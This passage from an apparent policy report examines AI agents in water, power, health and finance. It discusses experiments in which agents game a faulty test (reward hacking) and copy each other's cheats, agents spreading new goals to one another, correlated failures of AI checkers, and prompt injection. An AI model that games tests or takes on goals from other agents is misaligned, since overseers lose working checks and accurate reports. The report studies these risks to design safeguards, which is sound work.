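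In its discussion of structural risk, ASD's ACSC describes a similar cascade, in which agents produce made-up outputs that downstream agents accept as true. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) calls the end state a false consensus and traces it to agents repeatedly reusing each other's text, which can make it look as if several agents have confirmed an early mistake.

Goals can spread in the same way. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), agents persuaded each other to adopt new goals through ordinary messages. They also saved the goals in files, which survived resets of the agents' working context. The goals did not spread to agents that had an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas.

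### Vaid's experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on this route, with 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

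Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work and varied its contents. A single cheat marked "accepted" in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for the model used in most experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

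Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planting one cheater in each and letting every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The share of cheats on one problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds where the planted honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

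Another experiment suggests that having one agent check another may not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. The rejected code had stayed in the record, where other agents could see a method that passed the test.

The percentages don't carry over to infrastructure because all the tasks were programming problems, most of the agents ran on one model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. A scheduling agent also seldom faces a task that it can complete only by breaking a rule. The mechanism could carry over wherever agents read each other's approved work. If one maintenance agent labels a pump shutdown "routine" to get it through, and the work-order system marks the order "accepted", other agents may copy the label. The utility could reduce this risk by keeping rejected orders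 out of the text that agents read, although Vaid did not test this.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that exchanges between agents could outnumber those involving people, but describes agents' behavior at that scale as very uncertain.

### What a second check adds

ASD's ACSC recommends using a second agent to check tasks against policy, and redundant agents to check each other's outputs. It suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. These recommendations don't specify whether the agents should run on different models, which greatly affects how much the additional agents help.

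Suppose each of two checks misses 1% of dangerous orders. If they fail independently, both miss the same order 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or 0.01%. Engineers adjust this figure with the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and so defeat both components at once. With a failure rate *p* for each check, the chance that both fail is roughly

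βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If β is 10%, this comes to 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%. The two checks fail together about 11 times as often as the independent calculation predicts. A third check of the same kind barely helps, because the shared failures alone keep the rate at 0.1%.

The 1% and the 10% are illustrative. For physical equipment, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) suggests β values of 11% to 20%, after a review of some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. An earlier handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. For process transmitters, which include level sensors, the suggested value is 15%. The water utility should therefore not assume that its two level sensors fail independently, especially if they are the same make and the same technician calibrates both.

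### How often AI models fail together

For AI models, researchers usually measure the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 if two models fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. If both models have the same failure rate *p*, the chance that both fail is p² + ρp(1 − p).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. The mean correlation between models was 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

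Other measured correlations range from 0.21 to 0.53. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight models that compared pairs of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, found 0.34 between model families and 0.53 within them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mix of mathematics and general questions and found 0.46 between suppliers and 0.53 within them.

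The last column below applies each correlation to two checks that each miss 1% of dangerous orders.

| Source of the correlation | ρ | Both checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 0 | 0.01% |
| Illustrative β of 10% | about 0.10 | 0.11% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 0.21% |
| *SynthAVE*, different families | 0.34 | 0.35% |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 0.40% |
| Chen, different suppliers | 0.46 | 0.46% |
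| *SynthAVE*, same family | 0.53 | 0.53% |

On these figures, the illustrative 10% is optimistic for two AI checks. This extrapolation is rough, because Kohli's models were wrong on about 30% of the items, many of which people also disagreed about, and nobody knows whether the same correlation holds for rare mistakes on work orders. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

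A second check is still worth having, because at Kohli's correlation it would catch about 60% of the dangerous orders that the first one missed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested 48 versions of one program, all written by AI agents, on a million cases each. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, majority voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and human programmers failed together in a similar way in a 1986 experiment.

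If the utility combines its checks by majority vote, two weak models can overrule a good one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. If any single check can block an order, a dangerous order gets through only when all of them miss it. This rule also causes more needless refusals, up to 2% of safe orders if each of two checks wrongly refuses 1%.

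No voting scheme can correct a false input that every checker receives. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) make this point in *More Agents, More Reliable?* about agents that extract hazard warnings from chemical records. They add that the vote counter can also fail. In their model, a counter that failed on 5% of requests would largely cancel the advantage of three models over the middle one alone.

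### One supplier, many operators

The same arithmetic applies to a region whose utilities all rent the same model. Suppose 50 utilities each lose their agent 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the outages are independent, ten of them will practically never lose their agents at the same moment. If a shared provider causes 10% of the downtime, all 50 lose their agents together for about nine hours a year. Each utility records about 88 hours of downtime in both cases, so no single operator can see the difference from its own records. The difference becomes visible only when neighbours that normally lend each other staff all need extra staff at once.

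A bad model update is harder to notice than an outage, during which each controller can return to its ordinary set points. If a new version of the model misread a common field in work orders, every customer could receive the fault on the same day, while the agents kept running and no fallback started.

Operators may also share a supplier without knowing it. Two agents from different vendors can use the same cloud region or the same software for connecting to tools. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

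In an SC Media commentary, Travis Rosiek of the data-security company Rubrik cites a warning from Americans for Responsible Innovation that the AI sector is concentrated among a few foundation models, and that it and existing critical sectors depend on each other. The warning is plausible, but the commentary gives no market shares or counts of operators that use the same model.

### When one sector's outage reaches another

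A power cut stops the utility's pumps. If the tank starts at 4.0 m, the town again has a little over eight hours of water, which is probably enough to bring in a generator. But if the same power cut disables the data centre that hosts the work-order system, staff have to find a crew and a generator without that system.

Such dependence can be circular. The power company may need the cloud service to plan its repairs, while the data centre needs the power company once its backup fuel runs out. If each organisation assumes in its recovery plan that the other is working, both plans can fail together, even if each seems sound when reviewed separately.

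Agents could also link sectors even when nothing has broken. If 50 utilities ran similar agents that all started a 200-kilowatt pump when the price fell at 2 a.m., the grid would gain 10 megawatts of demand almost at once. A random delay of a few minutes at each utility would spread the load at very little cost.

### Remedies and their costs

Using a second supplier reduces shared errors, but by an uncertain amount. Replacing a checker from the same model family with one from another would cut joint failures by about a third based on the figures from *SynthAVE*, but by only about an eighth based on Chen's. The utility would also have to pay for two contracts and test two models after every update. A second supplier may not help if both models read the same poisoned comment. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) lists shared prompt templates and document sources, as well as shared models, among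 the causes of identical failures.

**Checks without AI.** Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that the most important checks need a deterministic program, one that always gives the same answer to the same input. They estimate from Kohli's panel that β for AI reviewers could be as high as 46%, whereas IEC 61508 expects roughly 0.5% to 5% for diverse programmable electronics. They call the comparison only indicative, because Kohli's models weren't auditing anything. A comment can't override a rule such as "no orders on protective devices", but the rule catches only the cases its author anticipated. If the rule and the agent rely on the same asset register, errors in the register affect both.

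A model on the utility's own server keeps working during a cloud outage, as long as the server has power. The utility must buy and maintain the hardware, and perhaps accept a weaker model. Tunctürk and colleagues tested a small model they chose as typical of local hosting. It failed 30 of 70 runs on chemicals with several hazard warnings, while the best commercial model failed none. If 50 utilities install the same model locally, they still share its errors. For pumping, ordinary set points in the controller are a cheaper fallback and need no model.

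**Limits on what agents accept.** The forecasting agent could be limited to sending the scheduler a number, a date and a source, with no free text that might carry an instruction. A simple program could then compare the 900 cubic metres with metered demand on recent nights and hold the schedule for a person to review if the two differ too much. This check would also hold up some correct forecasts, such as one for a night when the fire service needs water, and banning free text discards explanations that might have helped the scheduler. Warnings are easier to add but less dependable. In Vaid's experiments, one warning left 20% of agents cheating when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% when the record showed it as already accepted.

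The correlation studies measure how often models err together on test questions, not how many operators share a model or how often agents fail together while scheduling pumps or dispatching crews. To estimate the risk from supplier concentration, a regulator would need to know each operator's model and version, tool software and cloud region, and how long it can run without each. Suppliers may decline to disclose some of this. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading scheme caps an AI auditor's technical independence at 1 out of 3 when such details are missing, and a regulator could treat missing supplier details with similar caution.

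## Comparison with established security frameworks

To make agents safer, a regulator could write new rules or extend the frameworks operators already follow. Most of those frameworks predate agents, so the choice depends on how much of them still works for agents.

### What each framework is for

The Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 is NIST's voluntary guidance for managing cyber risk. It lists desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that an organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users, services and hardware, though it can choose how to do so. A profile applies these outcomes to a particular setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a draft profile for AI.

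NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of specific safeguards, called controls, such as AC-6, which requires least privilege. SP 800-207 describes zero trust architecture, and the agent designs borrow their decision and enforcement points from it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards* reports that NIST has named SP 800-207 as a possible reference for its agent identity project.

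IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems, including their zones and conduits. IEC 61508 covers functional safety and grades each safety function by how reliably it must work when needed.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) sets minimum security requirements for AI models and systems, from design to end of life, in TS 104 223. CISA and ASD's ACSC list it among the top technical standards for AI, together with a companion guide (TR 104 128) and a report on securing the data supply chain (TR 104 048), but they caution that current international AI standards are broadly aimed at IT environments. The water utility could use TS 104 223 when it chooses a supplier for its agent, but it would still need IEC 62443 for the plant network and IEC 61508 for the tank's independent trip.

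### What carries over and what doesn't

Many of the existing rules were written for software that follows a fixed program. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), which reports on a roundtable about US federal agencies, points out that AI systems do more than execute predefined logic and increasingly take actions themselves. Some organisations also approve software only once, at installation, but an agent can change its behaviour afterwards.

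The last column of the table lists needs that none of these frameworks appears to meet in full.

| Function | Carries over | Needs adapting, and why | No clear equivalent, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A unique, traceable identity for each service (CSF) | Record who delegated the task as well, because agents often act for someone else | Proof that a rented model is unchanged, because the supplier can replace it behind the same key |
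| Authorisation | Least privilege (SP 800-53) and a check on every request (SP 800-207) | Set permissions for each task, because the agent chooses its own steps | A test of the whole plan, because several permitted steps can add up to harm |
| Segmentation | Zones and conduits (IEC 62443) | Check the content of messages, because a harmful command can use an approved path | A boundary for instructions hidden in text, because a firewall can't tell them from comments |
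| Change control | Testing and approval before a change (SP 800-53) | Test again after every model update, because the first approval covered an older version | Control of changes that involve no new version, because new text can alter what the agent does |
| Logging | Protected event logs (SP 800-53) | Keep what the agent read, because the same input may not reproduce the action | A reliable record of the agent's reasons, because its own explanation may be wrong |
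| Safety | An independent safety system (IEC 61508) | Add AI failures to the hazard analysis, because an agent creates new ways to fail | An accepted way to certify a language model for a safety function, because nobody can fully specify its behaviour |
| Recovery | Backups and practised restoration (CSF) | Test the agent before restarting it, because a clean copy may repeat the fault | An agreed pass mark for that test, because nobody has established how many good runs are enough |

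Least privilege can be hard to adapt to AI agents. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains that an agent's behaviour may evolve as it gathers information, so its owner can't easily list in advance what access it needs. NIST therefore asked whether permissions should adapt in real time. Letting permissions widen would be risky, because a poisoned document might cause the system to grant the agent access it doesn't need. Permissions that can only narrow during a task, as in Tallam's design, avoid this problem.

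SP 800-53 also has a control for predictable behaviour, SI-10(3), which requires organisations to verify that a system responds to invalid input in a documented way. For example, a tester can type letters into a pump-number field and check that an error appears. The contractor's comment about the float switch is valid text, however, so such a test would not catch it. To apply the control to an agent, the utility would have to define the forbidden effect, such as an order on a protective device, and test whether the gateway refuses it.

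Logging requires fewer new methods. CISA and ASD's ACSC want logs to distinguish an AI system's identity from ordinary user and machine identities, which most logging systems can probably do with an extra field. Recording the agent's reasons is harder, and the agencies call it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions would be adequate for OT.

Functional safety standards are difficult to apply to AI agents, partly because the required evidence is hard to produce. At the second of IEC 61508's four integrity levels, a safety function that is rarely called on must fail on fewer than one in 100 occasions. By the rule of three, a utility relying on tests alone would need about 300 independent trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence, and it would have to start again after each model update. The standard also requires evidence of how the software was specified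 and built, which a utility using a vendor's language model could hardly supply. CISA and ASD's ACSC say more cautiously that AI systems may not meet the rigorous safety standards that OT demands. The independent trip avoids this problem because it contains no AI, so its existing safety case still holds as long as the agent can't reach it.

Recovery guidance has been adapted the most for agents. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) builds on the CSF and NIST's incident-response guide, citing specific CSF outcomes throughout. However, MeriTalk quotes a warning from NIST's workshop report that incident-response life cycles designed for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI.

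### The AI profile of the Cybersecurity Framework

Megas and colleagues divide the Cyber AI Profile into three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. They state that the profile is not meant to replace existing frameworks. NIST published the preliminary draft in December 2025, received more than 1,400 comments and planned to follow it with an initial public draft.

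Many commenters wanted more about agents in the profile. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for a working session in May offered three options: a separate section on agents, additions throughout the profile, or additions only where agents raise distinctive problems. NIST preferred the third, arguing that a separate section would be harder to apply alongside the rest of the profile and that additions everywhere would give agents too much weight. It likewise preferred to add zero trust only to selected outcomes.

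The essay gives examples for each of the six functions. An organisation would set transaction limits and require extra approval for sensitive operations ("govern"), list every tool and connector an agent can use ("identify") and keep secrets out of prompts ("protect"). It would also watch for unusual sequences of actions ("detect"), prepare a procedure for hijacked instructions ("respond") and recheck the agent's behaviour before restoring its access ("recover"). NIST offered these as topics for discussion and had not adopted them. Most would fit the water utility well, though none deals specifically with a physical process.

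It is difficult to decide where agents need new security practices, as a dispute over one sentence in the draft shows. For many outcomes, the draft says only that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April session defends this approach by noting that encrypting a stored model is no different from encrypting other stored data. Some commenters replied that the phrase can obscure what AI systems need, and suggested agreeing on minimum standards for telemetry, agent privileges and recovery tests, among other things.

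NIST's preferred replacement was "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is better because the old wording could suggest that someone had shown ordinary practice to be enough, while the new wording means only that NIST found nothing to add. For each outcome marked this way, a utility should still ask whether ordinary practice is enough for software that chooses its own actions.

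### COSIS: adapting SP 800-53

NIST is also adapting its control catalogue through overlays, which customise the controls for a particular technology or setting. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, under the catalogue, organisations choose how often to review accounts, and an overlay for agents could set that interval to one week.

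The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed it Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the September executive order. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI development. The utility would need the multi-agent overlay if its forecasting and scheduling agents work together.

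Neither agent overlay was available at the October update. The page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) aimed to release drafts of the general volume and the predictive overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). The October page listed neither, so the project appears to be behind schedule. The agent volume comes last in the planned order, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. More than 500 responses to a government request for information on agent security will inform that volume, according to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026).

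In the meantime, the predictive outline is still useful to the water utility. One of its two examples is a model that analyses sensor data, predicts equipment failures and automates work orders for preventive maintenance, much as the utility's agent does when it detects that pump 2 is drawing too much current. The utility could start with the controls under consideration, which include least privilege, change control, event logging and fail-safe procedures. It would have to add its own rule for the free-text note on a work order, because a predictive model does not normally write instructions for a crew.

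NIST's overlays may leave a gap for accidents because its staff match controls to the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. That taxonomy doesn't cover an agent misreading a contractor's honest note, although a control chosen to stop an attack may well stop the resulting order too. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy focused on attacks against agents, with comments open until 18 December. The draft should provide a better list of attacks for the agent overlay, but it won't add accidents.

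The outline also assumes that each AI system belongs in the US government's "moderate" impact category and that its owner has already put the matching controls in place. Under the federal definitions, a failure that could kill someone has a high impact. A utility with houses below its tank might therefore need to start with stricter controls. NIST has said it will revisit this assumption.

The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST says organisations may borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

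### The dispute over new rules

ASD's ACSC and its partners want organisations to handle agents within established cyber security frameworks. They argue that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems, which run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats. NIST likewise expects the AI controls in its overlays to be largely similar to those for any other software.

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, is even more confident. In Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment*, he says that anyone who follows IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI" because zones and conduits block any communication that the plant hasn't explicitly allowed. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has likewise extended its existing controls to agents with a companion guide, so that security teams don't have to adopt a new framework.

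Jennifer Ewbank, a former deputy director of the CIA for digital innovation, writes in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* that current frameworks, including the CSF, do not address the layer where an agent makes decisions. She says a harmful agent can look exactly like one doing its job until the outcome is apparent. She wants US agencies to set minimum requirements for agents in critical infrastructure: protection against prompt injection, a documented way for people to override consequential decisions, logs of all autonomous actions, and isolation that limits the damage from a compromised agent.

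ASD's ACSC acknowledges that the relevant standards are immature and that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. CISA and ASD's ACSC list the lack of AI standards for operational technology as a challenge for operators.

The two sides differ less on content than on whether operators should have a choice. NIST's May essay, published after Ewbank's article, contains a version of each of her four requirements.

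Some evidence suggests that operators neglect security guidance they already have. Food Engineering cites an IBM study in which 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI. Every major security framework includes access control, so these organisations apparently didn't apply guidance that was available to them. This fits both the agencies' view that existing practices address much of the risk and Ewbank's view that voluntary guidance isn't enough. It is fairly weak evidence for either, because the article gives no figure for organisations without a breach, many of which may lack the same controls.

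Making requirements mandatory also has drawbacks. NIST cited rapid change in AI as one reason for dropping priority ratings from its profile, and detailed legal requirements would probably go out of date just as fast. Ewbank's four requirements are general enough to last, but an operator could satisfy them only on paper. For example, the utility could claim to log every autonomous action by keeping the gateway's records, even if nothing recorded whether the pumps had run.

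Ewbank also wants to require operators in the highest-consequence sectors to assess both the likelihood and the impact of a compromised agent. Assessing impact would be useful, but the likelihood estimates would mostly be guesses, since even 1,000 clean work orders provide little evidence about rare failures.

### Both positions at the water utility

Suppose the utility installs a pump controller with a built-in AI feature, and the controller tries to send data to its manufacturer's cloud. No conduit allows that connection, so the firewall drops it without having to recognise AI. Reynolds is right about cases like this.

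Suppose the agent misreads a table of power prices and proposes to keep the pumps off from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. The manager approves the schedule without calculating the tank level, and the plant fetches it over the approved connection. The water falls 30 cm an hour, as in the earlier shutdown example, so the tank drops from 4.0 m to its 1.5 m minimum by about 6.20 a.m. and is at 1.0 m when the pumps start.

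| Protection | Effect on the bad schedule |
|---|---|
| Zones and conduits | None, because the schedule uses an approved path |
| Zero trust | None, because the server's key is valid and the approval is on record |
| Simple input checks | None, because the times and pump numbers are valid |
| Independent trip | None, because it protects only against overfilling |
| Protection against prompt injection | None, because nobody planted an instruction |
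| Human override | Works if someone notices in time |
| Log of autonomous actions | Explains the shortage the next day |
| Isolation of the agent | None, because the agent never left its zone |

Ewbank's minimum requirements are therefore little better than segmentation here. The example is a little unfair to Reynolds, who was talking about embedded AI, not agents that write schedules, and IEC 62443 covers much more than zones. Monitoring could also help. Lauren Blocker of the automation company Rockwell told Food Engineering that unexpected changes can be a sign of compromise even when they come through authenticated accounts. A ten-hour pause would stand out if the pumps usually stop for four, but someone would still have to act on the alert.

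A check on the schedule's physical effect would block the schedule before the pumps switched off. A short program outside the agent's control could calculate the tank level for each hour of the night and refuse any schedule that took the water below 1.5 m or above 4.6 m. If the manager had also set night limits, the monitor would take over when the water reached 3.0 m, at about 1.20 a.m.

NIST's May essay comes close to this when it suggests a second validation for high-consequence actions, but it doesn't mention calculating how an action would affect a physical process. The utility can require that calculation by adding a sentence to its existing change procedure, without waiting for COSIS or a new law.

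## Consequences for electricity, water, health care and finance

A utility can add a calculation to its own change procedure, but grid operators, hospitals and banks must also follow binding rules, most of which predate agents. The sectors differ most in how quickly a mistake does harm, which can take hours in a water tank but seconds with an instant payment. That difference largely determines which protections are worthwhile.

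### Electricity

The best-documented agents in production on a power grid are used to review maintenance plans. Power companies have to report when they want to take a generator or a line out of service. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 700 new requests a day. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) describes the agents that help check them. One compares the next day's requests with past ones and flags anomalies in a nightly report. Another answers questions about operating procedures, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. The system analyses more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions.

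Khuhro works for OATI, which sells the system. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan described the earlier pilot on CAISO's behalf in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, and they expected the AI's suggestions to remain advisory. The agents therefore seem to have gained no new authority when the system moved into production.

The eight minutes can't be compared directly with the 40 hours of analyst time that reviews take per day of outages. Forty hours spread over 700 requests is about 3.4 minutes each. If analysts still spent one minute on each request, they would need almost 12 hours and save about 28. Khuhro doesn't report how many hours they spend now.

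The account also doesn't report how often the agent misses problems. When asked about this, Khuhro's panel recommended comparing the AI with classical methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. But reviewers who look only at flagged requests can't catch a problem the agent failed to flag. CAISO could have them also check a random sample of unflagged requests. If 300 checks found no missed problems, the rule of three would put the share of unflagged requests with a problem below about 1%.

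Most other grid agents are still in research. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon will test AI tools in a control-room test centre. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, an agent that runs grid analyses for operators. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* lists a federal award for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" among 278 projects announced in July 2026, but the award doesn't show that the engine is in use.

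The worst credible failure is a cascading blackout. On 14 August 2003, alarm software at an Ohio utility failed without the operators noticing. Several lines tripped over the next two hours, and by the end of a final cascade lasting less than ten minutes, about 50 million people had no power. An agent that reviews planned outages could contribute to a similar blackout by failing to notice that taking two lines out for maintenance on the same day would leave the grid unable to survive the loss of a third. Engineers have a day to find the mistake, but they may have only minutes to respond once the third line fails.

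Agents may also make the grid harder for other operators to run. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which the grid's performance began to decline as more operators used AI. Operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected actions by those using it. The result comes from a working paper and has not yet been tested on a real grid.

In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the binding reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards require certified operators, an assessment of the grid at least every 30 minutes and a backup for the control centre. The operator has these duties even if an agent drafted the plan.

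According to Energy Central, NERC's cybersecurity rules, the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, contain no provisions for or against AI, so their effect on an agent depends on what the agent can do. The strictest rules apply to systems whose failure or misuse could affect the grid within 15 minutes. They would cover an agent that could open a breaker, and its owner would have to test and document each model update as a change. They probably don't cover an agent that reviews outages planned for tomorrow, although the standards may still protect the grid data it reads.

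NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology behind generation and transmission is now not covered by the mandatory rules for medium- and high-impact systems, and that attackers could combine many small compromises into a large one. FERC (2026) has since approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens protection for low-impact systems. NERC also wants to raise its project on third-party cloud services from medium to high priority. This project matters for agents because many of them run in a supplier's cloud.

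If the agent that reviews outage requests fails, analysts can go back to checking requests by hand and running the usual physics-based studies. On the grid itself, protective relays work without any agent, and operators keep power plants that can restart the network after a blackout.

### Water

Public accounts of language-model agents running water plants are hard to find, and the invented utility is probably more advanced than most real ones. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and about nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. Many have no security specialist and depend on a contractor who logs in remotely. Such a utility is likely to get an agent as a feature in a product it already uses, so the purchase contract may be its main chance to limit what the agent can do.

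Overfilling a tank is bad, but unsafe water is worse. Suppose the utility lets an agent set the chlorine dose, and the agent raises it from 1 milligram per litre to 10. The tank holds 2,000 cubic metres and the town draws 150 an hour, with the pumps replacing what it draws. If the water mixes evenly, the concentration after *t* hours is

C(t) = 10 − 9e^(−150t/2000)

The concentration in the tank passes 4 milligrams per litre, the US limit for the yearly average, after about 5.4 hours. Testing the tank water every two hours would catch the error well before then. Without a tank, the overdosed water would reach the first houses as soon as it had travelled down the pipe, so the utility should set a fixed maximum on the dosing pump itself, where the agent can't change it.

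US federal law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, to keep an emergency plan, and to review both every five years. It does not prescribe particular security controls. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued. A US water utility that uses an AI agent therefore has few binding security rules to apply to the agent.

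Water utilities can realistically fall back on manual operation, but only while they employ someone who knows how to run the pumps. In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a booster station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The crew switched to manual control, and customers kept their water.

### Health care

Many hospitals routinely use AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, but a clinician signs the note and the scribe takes no further action. The nine agents in Maiti's study, the best-described in health care, treated no patients, but an agent with access to a health company's servers can expose records or take down a service that clinics need.

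An agent can harm a patient quickly. If it merged the records of two people with the same name, one of them could within an hour receive a drug they are allergic to. Losing a shared service causes harm more slowly but affects many more people. In February 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to enter the network of Change Healthcare, which processes a large share of US medical claims. The company disconnected its systems, and hospitals and pharmacies had trouble with claims and payments for weeks. The attack exposed the data of about 190 million people. An agent with the same credentials could have reached the same systems, although none was involved in this attack.

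The US health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to hospitals, insurers and the suppliers that handle patient data for them. A supplier whose agent reads patient records has to sign a contract accepting its duties under the law. HIPAA's security rule requires a unique identity for each user, records of activity, data backups and a plan for working in an emergency. Its privacy rule limits most uses of data to the minimum necessary, with an exception for treatment, so a billing agent should see the procedure codes and not the whole chart. Many of the protections in the agent architectures would help a hospital meet these existing duties.

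HIPAA protects information and doesn't address whether an agent's medical advice is right, but medical-device law partly does. Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is not a device, provided they can review the basis for its recommendation themselves. Software that changed an infusion pump's rate would be a device and would need the regulator's authorisation. A manufacturer can ask the regulator to approve a plan for later changes, which could help with model updates. However, such a plan would be a poor fit for a general-purpose model that its supplier replaces without notice.

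Hospitals already have downtime procedures for computer failures, which rely on paper charts, printed medication lists and read-only copies of records. A hospital that uses an AI agent must also keep the copies where the agent cannot access them. Staff need a list of the changes the agent made before the failure, because the copies may contain its errors, such as wrongly merged records.

### Finance

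Banks have used trading algorithms and fraud models for decades, but these follow fixed programs or score transactions, so they aren't agents in the sense used here. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced schemes that would let AI agents pay on a customer's behalf. The announcements describe plans and include no figures for how much money agents move.

A failure of ordinary trading software shows how fast losses can grow. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital installed new code on seven of its eight servers. Its systems sent staff 97 warning emails before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Old code on the eighth server then sent millions of unwanted orders, and the company lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a failure that took 12 minutes to contain, the time estimated earlier for the utility's agent, would cost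 over $120 million.

Payments are smaller but can be harder to reverse. An instant payment typically arrives within seconds, and the bank may be unable to get it back. An agent that reads a forged invoice could pay a criminal before anyone saw an alert. A fixed limit on each payment and a waiting period for new payees would reduce the loss. In the *NOMOS* tests, however, injected payments to payees the user already knew still went through.

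Securities rules already require something close to a policy enforcement point. In the United States, a broker with direct access to a market must check orders against preset limits before sending them, and must keep those checks under its own control. European rules require trading firms to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Both requirements apply whether the orders come from a person, a fixed algorithm or an agent.

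The way regulators supervise banks' models suits AI agents less well. In 2011 guidance, US regulators told banks to document each model, have independent staff validate it and compare its results with actual outcomes. A bank can do this for a credit-scoring model, which takes the same types of input each time. If an agent chooses its own steps, the bank would have to validate the agent's tools and limits as well as its model.

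In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their technology suppliers, report major incidents and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports a critical function. Supervisors can also oversee the most important suppliers directly. DORA comes closer than the other sectors' rules to giving regulators the data they would need to estimate supplier concentration.

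A bank can usually stop an agent more safely than a water utility can, because stopping a payment only delays it. Trading is an exception because a firm that cancels all its orders may still hold unhedged shares, so a human trader has to be ready to take over.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

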